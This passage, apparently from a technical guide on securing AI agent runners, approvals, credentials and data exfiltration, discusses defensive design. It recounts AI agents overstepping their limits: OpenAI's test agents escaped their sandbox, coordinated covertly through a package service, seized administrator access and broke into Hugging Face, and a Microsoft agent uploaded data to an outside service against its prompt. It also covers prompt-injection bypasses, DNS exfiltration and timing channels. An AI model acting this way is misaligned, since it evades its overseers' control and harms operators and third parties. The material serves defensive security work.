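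Malicious instructions that reach the builder can make it produce a harmful program, but nobody runs that program until the parent hands it over. Malicious instructions that reach the runner agent can affect only how it uses a program that it cannot edit. But compiling often executes code, so the build itself needs a sandbox. L3M enforces human approval of Makefiles for everyone, whereas the split between builder and runner is an optional pattern for developers. The parent can also hand over a harmful program without inspecting it.

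### The record of approvals

A one-time number works only if the record of used numbers is correct, so the record helps prevent reuse as well as giving investigators a history. An agent that could edit the record could delete the entry showing that an approval had been used, and then use the approval again. In Jing's system, the record, the gate and the policy file are outside the area where the agent can write. L3M divides write access further. Only the harness can write an agent's log, only a person can write the list of approved Makefiles, and only a parent agent or a person can write an agent's grant.

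The shop's runners shut down after each job, so they can't keep the record. They need a shared service that changes a number from unused to used in a single step. If checking and marking were separate steps, two runners could both read the same number as unused and go ahead.

Jing measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to a simple shared log file at once. The loss was 9.66 per cent with two writers, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. Twelve lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped such lines without warning. Earlier tests had shown a complete record because they ran one action at a time. Jing fixed the losses by making each program lock the file and confirm that its entry had reached the disk before unlocking the file. After that, no records disappeared with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as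 long.

If one of the lost entries recorded that an approval had been used, that approval would work again. Kodathala and colleagues use a common protection for logs, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. This reveals tampering with entries in the log but can't detect entries that never reached it.

A long record can also slow the system down. At 50,000 entries, Jing's system took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest one. Reading the file backwards cut the search for a recent entry from about 164 milliseconds to less than one, but finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. An attacker could slow the system by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. A runner that checks the expiry time first can reject an old approval without searching the record.

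Backups are another risk, because if the shop restores yesterday's copy of the record after a disk failure, every approval used since that copy was made looks unused. Kodathala and colleagues similarly found that five of the toolkits they audited executed an approved action twice when someone restored an earlier state of the run. Short expiry times limit the damage, since most of those approvals will already have expired.

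*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft that has not been adopted as a standard, would let outsiders check approvals without access to the company's systems. It forbids anyone from approving an action they initiated. It also makes an authorisation unusable once it has been refused or used, so an agent could not take a refused request to a more lenient engineer.

### What an approval cannot establish

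A valid approval shows that a particular key signed particular bytes, but not that signing them was wise. Eisenach and colleagues say that in L3M the harness enforces the human's choice but cannot make it a good one. If the engineer approves `servers = 0` by mistake, the hash will match, the signature will be genuine, and the runner will remove every checkout server. The signature is the same whether the engineer reads every line or approves out of habit.

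An action can also become unsafe after it is approved, even if its bytes stay the same. Suppose the engineer approves shutting down the idle servers in the shop's standby region at 10:30. At 10:40 the main region fails and customers move to the standby servers. At 10:50 the runner finds a matching hash, a genuine signature and an unused number, and shuts down the only servers still working. A shorter expiry time would make this less likely. A better safeguard is to write the engineer's assumption into the approval as a condition, such as "these servers have no traffic", and have the runner check it immediately before acting.

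## The runner: executing one approved job in confinement

The runner needs a login for the production servers, but a good design grants it for one approved job and withdraws it when the job ends.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose the shop's engineer has approved raising the connection limit on `checkout-3` from 100 to 200. A small controller program, outside the runner, sees the job in the queue and starts a new runner for it. The durations below are examples:

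| Step | What happens | Authority the runner holds | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The controller creates a clean environment from a fixed image | It can contact the job queue, the record of approvals, the credential service and the log | Until deletion, about a minute later |
| Check | The runner copies the file and compares it with the approval | It can read that file and mark that approval as used | A few seconds |
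| Run | The credential service verifies the approval itself and issues a login, and the runner applies the file | It can change the connection limit on `checkout-3` | Until the job finishes, or five minutes at most |
| Report | The credential service cancels the login, and the runner sends its result | It can add entries to the log | A few seconds |
| Destroy | The controller deletes the environment | None | |

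The controller deletes the runner, rather than leaving it to stop itself, because a compromised runner could keep working. A limit longer than five minutes would give an intruder more time, but a shorter one could interrupt a slow job and leave the server partly changed. Debnath suggests checking after each job that the real servers match the plan.

The runner in his InfoQ article follows the same outline using Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. It creates a namespace (a named section of the cluster) for each job, runs OpenTofu, and deletes the namespace even if the job fails. But the printed code starts OpenTofu on the runner's own machine and never passes it the namespace's name, so the job runs outside the namespace meant to isolate it. The code also supplies no credential for the job, so OpenTofu has to use whatever logins the machine already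 has, and those remain after the job ends.

Debnath's runner also needs permission to clean up. Because it gives each namespace a random name, in practice this means permission to delete any namespace in the cluster. Deleting a namespace deletes everything in it, so a compromised runner could wipe out an application unrelated to its job. This is another reason to leave deletion to a separate controller.

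A job can use a credential that never enters its environment. Microsoft does this for the code that its Azure SRE Agent writes. Programs such as git request a login as usual but receive a meaningless handle. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the handle with a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, so a handle for updating one code repository can't update another. An intruder can misuse the handle within those limits but can't copy the credential itself. But the proxy can obtain every credential the jobs use, so it needs as much protection as the shop's credential service.

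### Namespaces, containers and virtual machines

The damage a hijacked job can do to its neighbours depends on what it shares with them. A Kubernetes namespace separates names and permission rules, so two teams can each have a program called `checkout`, and an administrator can restrict a user to one team's namespace. But the two teams' programs may still run on the same machines.

All pods (groups of one or more containers that run together) in a cluster can communicate with each other by default, according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*. A namespace alone does not change that, nor does it limit the pod's service account, the identity the pod uses to make requests to the cluster. If an administrator has given that account permissions over the whole cluster, the pod can use them from any namespace. Google Cloud notes that tenants in separate namespaces also share the control plane, the software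 that manages the cluster.

Debnath acknowledges that the namespaces in his example have neither network rules nor narrow service accounts. An administrator can add a network policy to restrict connections between pods, but the policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that supports such policies. Trying a forbidden connection from a test pod would show whether the policy is enforced.

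A container restricts what a program can see of the machine's files, network and other programs. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the kernel can break out and reach the machine's files and the other containers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Firecracker starts lightweight virtual machines quickly, and Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside such machines.

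| Boundary | What the job shares with its host and neighbours | What an intruder inside could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace alone | The kernel, the network and the cluster's control plane | Every other pod over the network, anything the service account permits, and the whole machine after a kernel flaw |
| Container with a working network policy and a narrow service account | The kernel and the control plane | The permitted destinations, and the whole machine after a kernel flaw |
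| Lightweight virtual machine with the same limits | The hardware, the software that runs virtual machines, and the control plane | The permitted destinations, and the host after a flaw in the virtual machine software |

Debnath recommends Firecracker or Kata once several tenants share the system or auditors require strict separation. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* says that clusters where tenants may run untrusted code will probably need both strict network policies and a sandbox such as Firecracker. Microsoft chose small virtual machines over containers because it wanted each agent's code to have its own kernel without a long wait at start-up. An approved job still needs protection, because the engineer who read it probably did not read the third-party plugins that OpenTofu also loads.

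Companies can also reserve certain machines for certain jobs, so that an escape exposes fewer other jobs. Kubernetes warns that this protection is incomplete. Each machine runs a management program called the kubelet, and a skilled attacker could use its permissions to move to other machines. In extreme cases, each tenant may need a separate cluster or even separate hardware.

### Where a job can send data

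A virtual machine with an open internet connection can send the shop's customer records anywhere. The runner therefore needs egress control as well as isolation, and the safest approach is to block every destination except the few that the job needs. To change the connection limit, the runner needs to reach only `checkout-3` and the internal services that handle the job.

A Microsoft agent had to interpret a screenshot in an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the image. Although the agent's prompt prohibited this, nothing on the network blocked it. The image was test data, but it could have been a customer's. Microsoft now blocks outbound connections by default, at a boundary that the model cannot change.

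A list of permitted sites is a coarse limit. If a job may contact GitHub to fetch the shop's code, an intruder could try to send data to another GitHub account. Microsoft's proxy will not supply the company's credential for any other repository, but to prevent this it would also have to reject requests that carry the intruder's own login.

Blocking web traffic can leave other channels open. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary web requests but allowed DNS queries, which programs use to look up internet addresses. The security company Check Point showed that these queries could carry user data out and commands back in. OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

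The company's own services can also be exits. Many jobs need to install software, so companies run package mirrors, which are internal servers that fetch packages from the internet and keep copies. Although the job itself has no internet access, an intruder who can make the mirror send other requests can reach the internet through it.

Jobs that can write to and read from the same service can pass data to each other through it, however well the virtual machines separate them. Logging is a difficult case because the runner has to report what it did, and people and agents later read those reports. A compromised runner could write secrets into the log for someone else to collect, or plant instructions there for the shop's agent.

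| Service | What the job needs from it | What an intruder could gain | A tighter arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | A few known packages | A route to anywhere the mirror can reach | Put the packages in the runner's image, so the job needs no mirror |
| Cache | Files that earlier jobs downloaded | Another job's data, or a chance to replace it | Let jobs read the cache but not write to it |
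| Log | A place to add entries | A place to leave secrets or instructions | Let the runner add entries but not read them, and treat the text as untrusted |

These measures have drawbacks. If the packages are in the image, for example, somebody has to rebuild the image whenever one of them needs a security update.

### What deletion removes

Deleting the environment stops the job's programs and erases its local files. So the next job can't find a credential that the last one left in a temporary folder, and an intruder loses any hidden program they installed in the runner.

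Deleting the runner does not reverse anything the job did elsewhere. If an intruder lowered the connection limit, it stays low, and customer records that have left the company stay with whoever received them. A stolen credential still works until it expires or someone revokes it. An intruder may also have used the job to create an account on `checkout-3`, and that account would still work after the job's credential had expired.

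In Kubernetes, a persistent volume (disk space that a pod can request) belongs to the cluster and can also outlast both the pod and its namespace. Kubernetes recommends a setting that deletes the volume once its user has finished, so that another namespace can't reuse it.

Deletion also destroys evidence, so the runner has to send its log elsewhere while it runs. The cleanup can fail, too. Debnath's code ignores errors when it deletes a namespace, and the deletion never starts if the runner's machine loses power. He suggests a separate program that removes old namespaces after a time limit.

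### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker was involved. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

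The environment resembled a runner with no gateway in front of it, because it executed whatever commands the agents chose. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container and, for these tests, no direct internet access. Agents could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design.

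OpenAI supplied a shared credential for fetching packages, but agents could also use it to write files. In May, agents in separate runs began using it to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, the package service, without exploiting a software flaw.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message in Artifactory, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and at about this time an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
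| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI discovers the administrator-level compromise and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory |
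| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Responders had linked the suspicious activity to the tests two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. The monitoring had worked, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have all the information.

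OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads before it restarted the tests, but the rebuilt Artifactory still accepted some writes from agents that presented no credential. Removing a credential limits what an agent can do only if the service requires one.

On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. Although the sandbox had failed, OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent's first attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which it could still contact.

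### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's workers were also runners of a kind, since they processed datasets that the public had uploaded. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of these workers, took full control of at least one production machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from one worker to administrator or machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

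Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and found the company's published packages clean. Hugging Face later published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes preparations on an outside machine, where Hugging Face found some of the agents' logs.

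An independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files. OpenAI's design assumed that these agents would work alone, but the shared service let each one use what the others had found.

Two credentials from Hugging Face's workers show how much a credential's permissions matter. One agent obtained a temporary credential that let it read information about a single machine and its pod. The agent also tried to list more of the cluster and read its secrets, but the credential didn't permit either. Another agent had a worker's service account that could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, though a program that processes datasets has no obvious need for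 that secret. With it, the agent could list about 54 clusters and other destinations and gained an administrator's read-only view of one cluster.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its rules on what may start in its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

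### What the agents left behind

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' containers could not have prevented this, because the keys were in a service that persisted across runs.

That day agents also took over a research cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. During the cleanup, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

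Earlier, agents had replaced a trusted image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it, but if one had, the agents would have controlled a new environment from the moment it started. A fresh runner is only as trustworthy as its image, so the controller should check the image's hash against a list that no job can edit.

### The changes OpenAI announced

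OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines. It is putting separate network controls around them at the sandbox and the cluster, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. It removed Artifactory from the environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other supporting services that these workloads can reach.

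Its main security lesson is that each protection needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent an attack, detect it and limit the damage. The isolation and the network rules around the July tests were not independent, because both relied on Artifactory only supplying packages. Once agents could make it do more than that, they could get past both.

OpenAI now also requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It eventually wants serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

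OpenAI has also extended the monitors that read models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The 27 June alert came much earlier and did not stop the tests, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than faster detection.

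Some of the other measures aim to change the agent's behavior. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions. That would make escapes much rarer, but with hundreds of agents making thousands of attempts, a company still needs a runner that can contain the few that try to escape.

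### The one system that stays exposed

Even a perfectly isolated runner has to be able to change its target. If an intruder takes over the runner during the connection-limit job, the virtual machine protects the other jobs and egress control blocks the internet. Neither protects `checkout-3`, because the job needs access to it. What the intruder can do there depends on the credential:

| What the job's credential permits | What an intruder could do to `checkout-3` |
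|---|---|
| Anything, as an administrator | Delete its data, stop the checkout, or create an account for later use |
| Editing one configuration file | Change any setting in that file, including ones that have nothing to do with the job |
| Setting the connection limit to between 50 and 400 | Choose a bad limit within that range |

To offer the narrowest credential, the shop has to build a small service on the server that accepts only this operation and checks the number. This is worth doing for changes that happen every week. Rare repairs will still need a broader login, for which the shop could require closer review and a shorter expiry.

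Some common jobs need broad access. A backup job has to read every customer record, so a compromised runner could read them all too. The shop can give that job a login that cannot change or delete anything, and allow it to send data only to the backup store. The shop should also stop the runner from reading or deleting older backups, so that an intruder can't destroy the copies needed for recovery.

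Splitting a large job also limits the damage. If the shop raises the connection limit on all forty servers using a separate job for each, a compromised runner has access to one server instead of forty. Debnath's target for starting a runner in a staging environment is under five seconds, so forty starts in a row would add at most 200 seconds.

The split would not help much if the malicious code were in the runner's image, because every job would start from that image and the intruder would reach the servers one by one. The shop could reduce that risk by changing one server first and having a separate program check it before the other 39 jobs receive their credentials. Visible damage, such as a failed checkout, would then stop at one server, but the check might miss a hidden account.

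## Secrets: what a stolen agent identity can read and send out

The shop's backup job changes nothing on the servers, but an intruder who took it over could copy every customer record. The shop can correct a bad connection limit in a minute, but it can't take back a copied record. Read access therefore needs its own defences, and which ones work depends on how the attacker gets in.

Suppose the shop also runs a support agent, which reads customers' emails and looks up their orders in a database of one million customers. An attacker might copy the agent's credential and use it from another machine, or might steer the agent itself, for example with instructions hidden in an email.

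### Stolen and steered identities

In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials belonging to Drift, a website chat agent owned by the software firm Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, which lets one service use an account at another without its password. According to Google's threat intelligence group, the attackers exported data in bulk from 8 August until at least 18 August, and more than 700 organisations may have lost data.

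The attackers searched the exports for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support records often contain these credentials because customers paste them into messages when they ask for help. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. This ended the attackers' access through Drift, but each organisation still had to find and replace any other credentials in its exported records.

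The security company GitGuardian describes an attack called GitLost, in which a prompt injection got an agent to use its existing access to code repositories on the attacker's behalf. GitHub had guardrails that should have blocked the request, but changing one word of the prompt got past them. Nobody stole a credential, and replacing the agent's credential would not have helped, because the agent would have used the new one in the same way.

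### Secrets within an agent's reach

Like a steered agent, an agent that makes a mistake is using its own valid access. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the PC and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords in them. According to its own output, the assistant leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

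The admission is weak evidence of exactly what leaked, because a model's account of its own actions can be wrong. To find out whether anyone used the passwords, the company would have to check the logs of the systems those passwords open. The ten sessions are more informative, because they suggest that a warning given in one session may not reach the next. Taking the passwords off the PC would therefore be more reliable than telling the assistant not to read them.

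Coding agents commonly run with the developer's own file permissions and credentials, as Docker points out in promoting its sandbox. Developers also write secrets into the instruction files that these agents read. Radware's *The New .env* examined such files in code repositories and found production database addresses that included the password. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Many developers who would never put a key in a setup guide apparently don't consider that strangers might read an agent's instructions.

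The code-analysis company Sonar describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware built to persist through the sessions of AI coding agents. Sonar says it searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the usual locations of Amazon cloud credentials and server login keys. All four companies sell security products, so they have an interest in publicising the problem, but others can easily check a list of file paths.

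### One theft, three designs

Suppose malware of this kind gets onto the support agent's machine and sends a thief every file and environment variable it finds.

If the agent holds the database password, the thief can log in from any machine that the database accepts and read all one million records. A database password often has no expiry date and works until an administrator changes it. Every other program that shares the password then needs the new one, which is a common reason for delay. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report that put the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository at 94 days.

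The shop could instead give the agent a token for the gateway. The gateway allows the agent only one request, which looks up a customer with an open ticket. On a typical day, 2,000 customers have open tickets. The thief can make that request from elsewhere until the token expires or the gateway's operators revoke it. No other program uses the token, so they can revoke it at once and break only the support agent.

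A credential broker works much like Microsoft's proxy for its Azure SRE Agent. The agent sends the broker a query without a password. The broker, which runs on a separate machine, adds the password and forwards the query to the database. Because the agent never receives the password, the model can't repeat it in an email.

The broker still has to recognise the agent. If it does this with a token stored in the agent's files, the thief can copy the token and use the broker from another machine. If it relies on a key locked inside the machine's security chip, the thief has to keep sending queries through the infected machine.

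| What the agent holds | What the thief can read | How long the access lasts | Who has to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database password | All one million records, from elsewhere | Until someone changes the password | The database administrator, with the owners of every program that shares the password |
| A token for the gateway | The 2,000 customers with open tickets, from elsewhere | Until the token expires or someone revokes it | The gateway's operators |
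| A key locked in the machine, with a broker adding the password | Whatever the broker will fetch, through the infected machine only | As long as the thief controls the machine | The broker's operators, or whoever can disconnect the machine |

A broker that forwards any query keeps the password secret, but someone who steers the agent could still read all one million records through it. The gateway reduces that number to 2,000 because it accepts only one narrow request. The shop should therefore put the broker behind the gateway and have it accept queries only from the gateway. Like Microsoft's proxy, the broker also needs close protection.

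### How much a thief can read in time

A rough calculation shows which limits matter. Let N be the number of records that the credential can reach, r the number of records the thief can read per minute, and t the number of minutes before the access ends. Then

records exposed = min(N, r × t)

In this invented example, a direct database login allows 10,000 records a minute, and the gateway allows 60 lookups a minute. The pattern does not depend on these exact rates.

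| Access | N | r | t | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password, changed after a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,440 | 1,000,000, after 100 minutes |
| Database login that expires after an hour | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 600,000 |
| Gateway token that lasts eight hours | 2,000 | 60 | 480 | 2,000, after about 33 minutes |
| Gateway token that lasts 15 minutes | 2,000 | 60 | 15 | 900 |
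| Steered agent behind the gateway, noticed after a day | 2,000 | 60 | 1,440 | 2,000 |

A shorter lifetime helps only if the token expires before the thief has read everything in reach, which takes N/r minutes. For the gateway token that is about 33 minutes, so cutting the lifetime from eight hours to one does not help against a fast thief, while cutting it to 15 minutes protects more than half the records. These are worst cases. A thief who copies the 15-minute token at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, enough to read about 450 records. The one-hour database login still exposes 600,000 people.

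The steered agent keeps receiving new tokens, so t is the time until someone notices, whatever token lifetime the shop has chosen. Only the scope and the rate limit reduce the damage. A limit of 60 lookups a minute is generous for an agent that answers perhaps 500 emails a day. A daily limit of 600 would leave room for ordinary work and cut the first day's loss from 2,000 records to 600.

The count also gives every record the same weight. If one support ticket contains the password to a customer's cloud account, as some records in the Drift exports may have, a thief can get that password with a single read in a few seconds.

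### Making a copied token useless elsewhere

OpenAI recommends starting each task with a token that records what the task allows and is bound to the running agent and to whoever requested the work. The agent then exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each intended for a particular resource and action. For example, the support agent's task token might cover a customer's ticket, number 4182. The agent presents it to the shop's credential service, which returns a five-minute token for reading that customer's orders through the gateway. If the five-minute token leaks, it won't give access to the payment system or another customer's record.

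A thief who copies the task token can also exchange it for the five-minute token, unless the credential service checks which machine sent the request. The OAuth standard for token exchange does not tightly link the two tokens, so cancelling the task token may leave the five-minute token working.

Both weaknesses exist because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The shop can instead bind a token to a private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. Two standard methods do this:

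- Under mutual TLS, the agent and the service each prove their identity with a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, and the service rejects the token on any connection made with another certificate. This becomes awkward when a proxy sits between them, because the service may then see the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's.
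- Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent signs a small proof for every request with its private key. The proof includes the time, the web address and the type of request, so it works through a proxy and a thief can't reuse it for long. It does not cover the contents of the request.

Neither method helps if the private key is in a file next to the token, since the same malware will copy both. A security chip prevents malware from copying the key by signing messages without revealing it. But malware that stays on the machine can still use the chip to sign messages.

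The agent also needs a way to obtain its first token. If it logs in with a stored password, an attacker can steal the password instead. Workload identity removes that password by having the system identify the program making the request. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. Typically, a small service on the machine checks facts about the program, such as its container image and the user account it runs under, then issues a short-lived certificate in that name.

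An intruder with full control of the machine can fake those facts and collect certificates for every program that runs there. The SPIFFE name also identifies only the software, not the task. Two copies of the support agent working on different tickets could have the same name, so the gateway would still need the task token to tell them apart.

| Defence | Against a copied credential | Against the real agent when someone steers it |
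|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Limits the thief to the time left | Little, because the agent receives new tokens |
| Binding to a key | Makes the copy useless unless the thief also has the key | Nothing |
| Workload identity | Leaves no permanent password to copy | Nothing, because the agent is the genuine program |
| Revocation | Ends access at every service that learns of it | Ends access if the agent can't get a new token |
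| Egress control on the agent's machine | Can stop the credential getting out, but not its use elsewhere | Blocks all but the permitted destinations |
| Narrow scope and a limit on reads | Reduces what the thief can read | Reduces what the agent can read |

Most of what companies call securing agent identities concerns the first four rows. That work is worth doing, and bound tokens might have made the Drift theft much harder if the keys had been stored out of the attackers' reach. But an agent that reads email from strangers is at least as likely to face steering as theft, and the last two rows matter most against steering.

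### Cutting off access

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If the shop only shuts down the support agent, a thief's copy of the token still works. If it only revokes the token, work already under way may continue, and the agent may obtain another token. The shop should block its credential service from issuing new credentials to this agent, revoke the tokens already issued, and stop the agent's current tasks.

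Revoking the existing tokens can be hard. Many tokens carry an expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a service can check them without contacting anyone. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The service could check every request with the issuer, but this adds a delay and makes the issuer a single point of failure. It could also download a list of revoked tokens every minute, which leaves a revoked token usable for up to a minute. If tokens last only five minutes, a company might reasonably do neither and let them expire.

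Someone also has to know that the credential leaked and act on it, which LiteLLM's staff failed to do with their exposed master key. A company can practise by revoking a spare credential and then trying it at every service that should reject it. OpenAI recommends running drills, including one in which an agent tries to transfer sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy.

### Why reading is the hard case

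Refusing an outgoing email that contains a customer's record leaves the record in the agent's context, and the agent can still put it anywhere else it has permission to write. This differs from an engineer refusing a change to a server, which leaves the server as it was.

Coding agents leaked internal company screenshots on a large scale in 2026 with no attacker involved. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. According to Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, developers had asked their agents to change something and show pictures from before and after. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but could not attach an image, so the agents created new public repositories,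 uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private proposal.

The agents had permission to take the screenshots, create repositories and post links, so a rule that checked each action separately would have allowed all of them. Glow, the security company that found the leak, says 93 per cent of cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, which a company would miss if it checked only its own GitHub organisation. Tools that search for leaked passwords didn't help either, because they read text, not pictures.

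Secrets can also leak through an agent's own records. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent kept secrets in a local settings file as part of a feature that remembers a user's approvals to reduce the number of prompts. Few users can have expected this feature to save a password, and some developers published the file with their code. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of the code, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents.

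Even an agent that writes nothing may disclose what it reads, because its software sends the text to a language model that usually runs on another company's servers. Roleke reports a test of this on a personal blog, using a program that recorded everything Codex and Claude Code sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects and asked the agents to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent sent at least one secret from each project in every run. The prompt invited them to open configuration files, so other tasks may expose less. Sending a secret to a model provider the user has chosen to trust is also much less serious than publishing it in a public repository. But an approval rule for outgoing messages would not have covered any of these transfers.

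Filters that search outgoing text for secrets catch careless leaks, but a steered agent can write a password backwards or spread it across several messages. L3M, Amazon's strict harness, removes strings that look like credentials from its tools' output, but Eisenach and colleagues do not claim that this provides any protection. They warn that an agent that can read a key can also copy it into a file it is allowed to publish, after which L3M has no control over the key.

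### A reader that cannot send

It is more reliable to prevent any single process from both reading private data and contacting the outside world. Eisenach and colleagues describe how to do this in L3M with two agents, using the example of a project with private source code and experiment logs. The private agent can read the project but has no network access. The researcher can search a few indexes of published papers but can't see the project. The two communicate only by mail inside L3M. The private agent might write "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", and the researcher would search, read and send back a summary.

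An attacker who plants instructions in a paper can take over the researcher, but the researcher knows nothing about the project except what the private agent's letters contain. This allows a limit on how much can leak:

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

S is the private source, M is everything the private agent writes to the researcher, E is everything the researcher sends to the outside, and Z is the public information that both can use. I(S; E | Z) measures how much E reveals about S to someone who already has Z, and H(M | Z) measures how much information M contains in total. The first step is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that reworking a message can't add information about where it came from. The last step holds because k bytes can hold at most 8k bits. The researcher's page requests can't reveal more about the source than the private agent's messages did,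 however many pages it requests.

If the letters total 200 bytes, the limit is 1,600 bits. Ten megabytes of source code contain 80 million bits, so at most 0.002 per cent of the code could leak. This limit protects a large body of code or a customer database very well, but it doesn't protect a password, because 1,600 bits are enough for six 256-bit encryption keys. The shop would still have to keep keys out of the private agent's reach.

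The limit holds only under conditions that are hard to meet. The letters must have a fixed total length, or the length could carry information. The calculation must also include every other way the private agent could signal to the researcher. For example, a hijacked private agent that can't write freely could send a letter in an even minute to mean 1 and in an odd minute to mean 0. L3M does not yet enforce any budget on what passes between the two agents, so the split is a pattern that a developer can choose, not a guarantee. L3M also does not prevent someone from giving one agent both the source code and open network access, which removes the protection.

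The summary that the researcher sends back may contain instructions from a malicious web page, and these could hijack the private agent. The private agent has no network access, but it can put secrets into its next question to the researcher. Over a long project, the total amount sent matters more than the size of each question. Fifty questions a day at 200 bytes each make 10,000 bytes. At that rate, ten megabytes would take 1,000 days to leak, but a single encryption key would fit in the first question.

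L3M's design treats the language model's provider as trusted, so the private agent's software can still send it source code even though the agent itself has no network access. A company that finds this unacceptable would have to run the model on its own machines.

Eisenach and colleagues have designed, but not built, a way to enforce a budget for leaked data. Each piece of stored data would have a label such as "payroll", and anything without a label would count as private. The harness would count how many bytes of each kind an agent had read, because nobody can tell which data an output came from once a model has reworked it. A second counter would record how much the agent had sent since reading that kind of data, and the leak could not exceed the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that has read 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte requests can have leaked at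 most 64 bytes.

The design also includes a much narrower channel. The agent with network access draws up a list of options, and the private agent replies only with the number of the option it chooses. A choice among 256 options carries at most 8 bits, however much private data the agent has read. But 32 such choices could transmit a 256-bit key, so the harness would also have to limit the number of choices.

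### Giving the agent less to read

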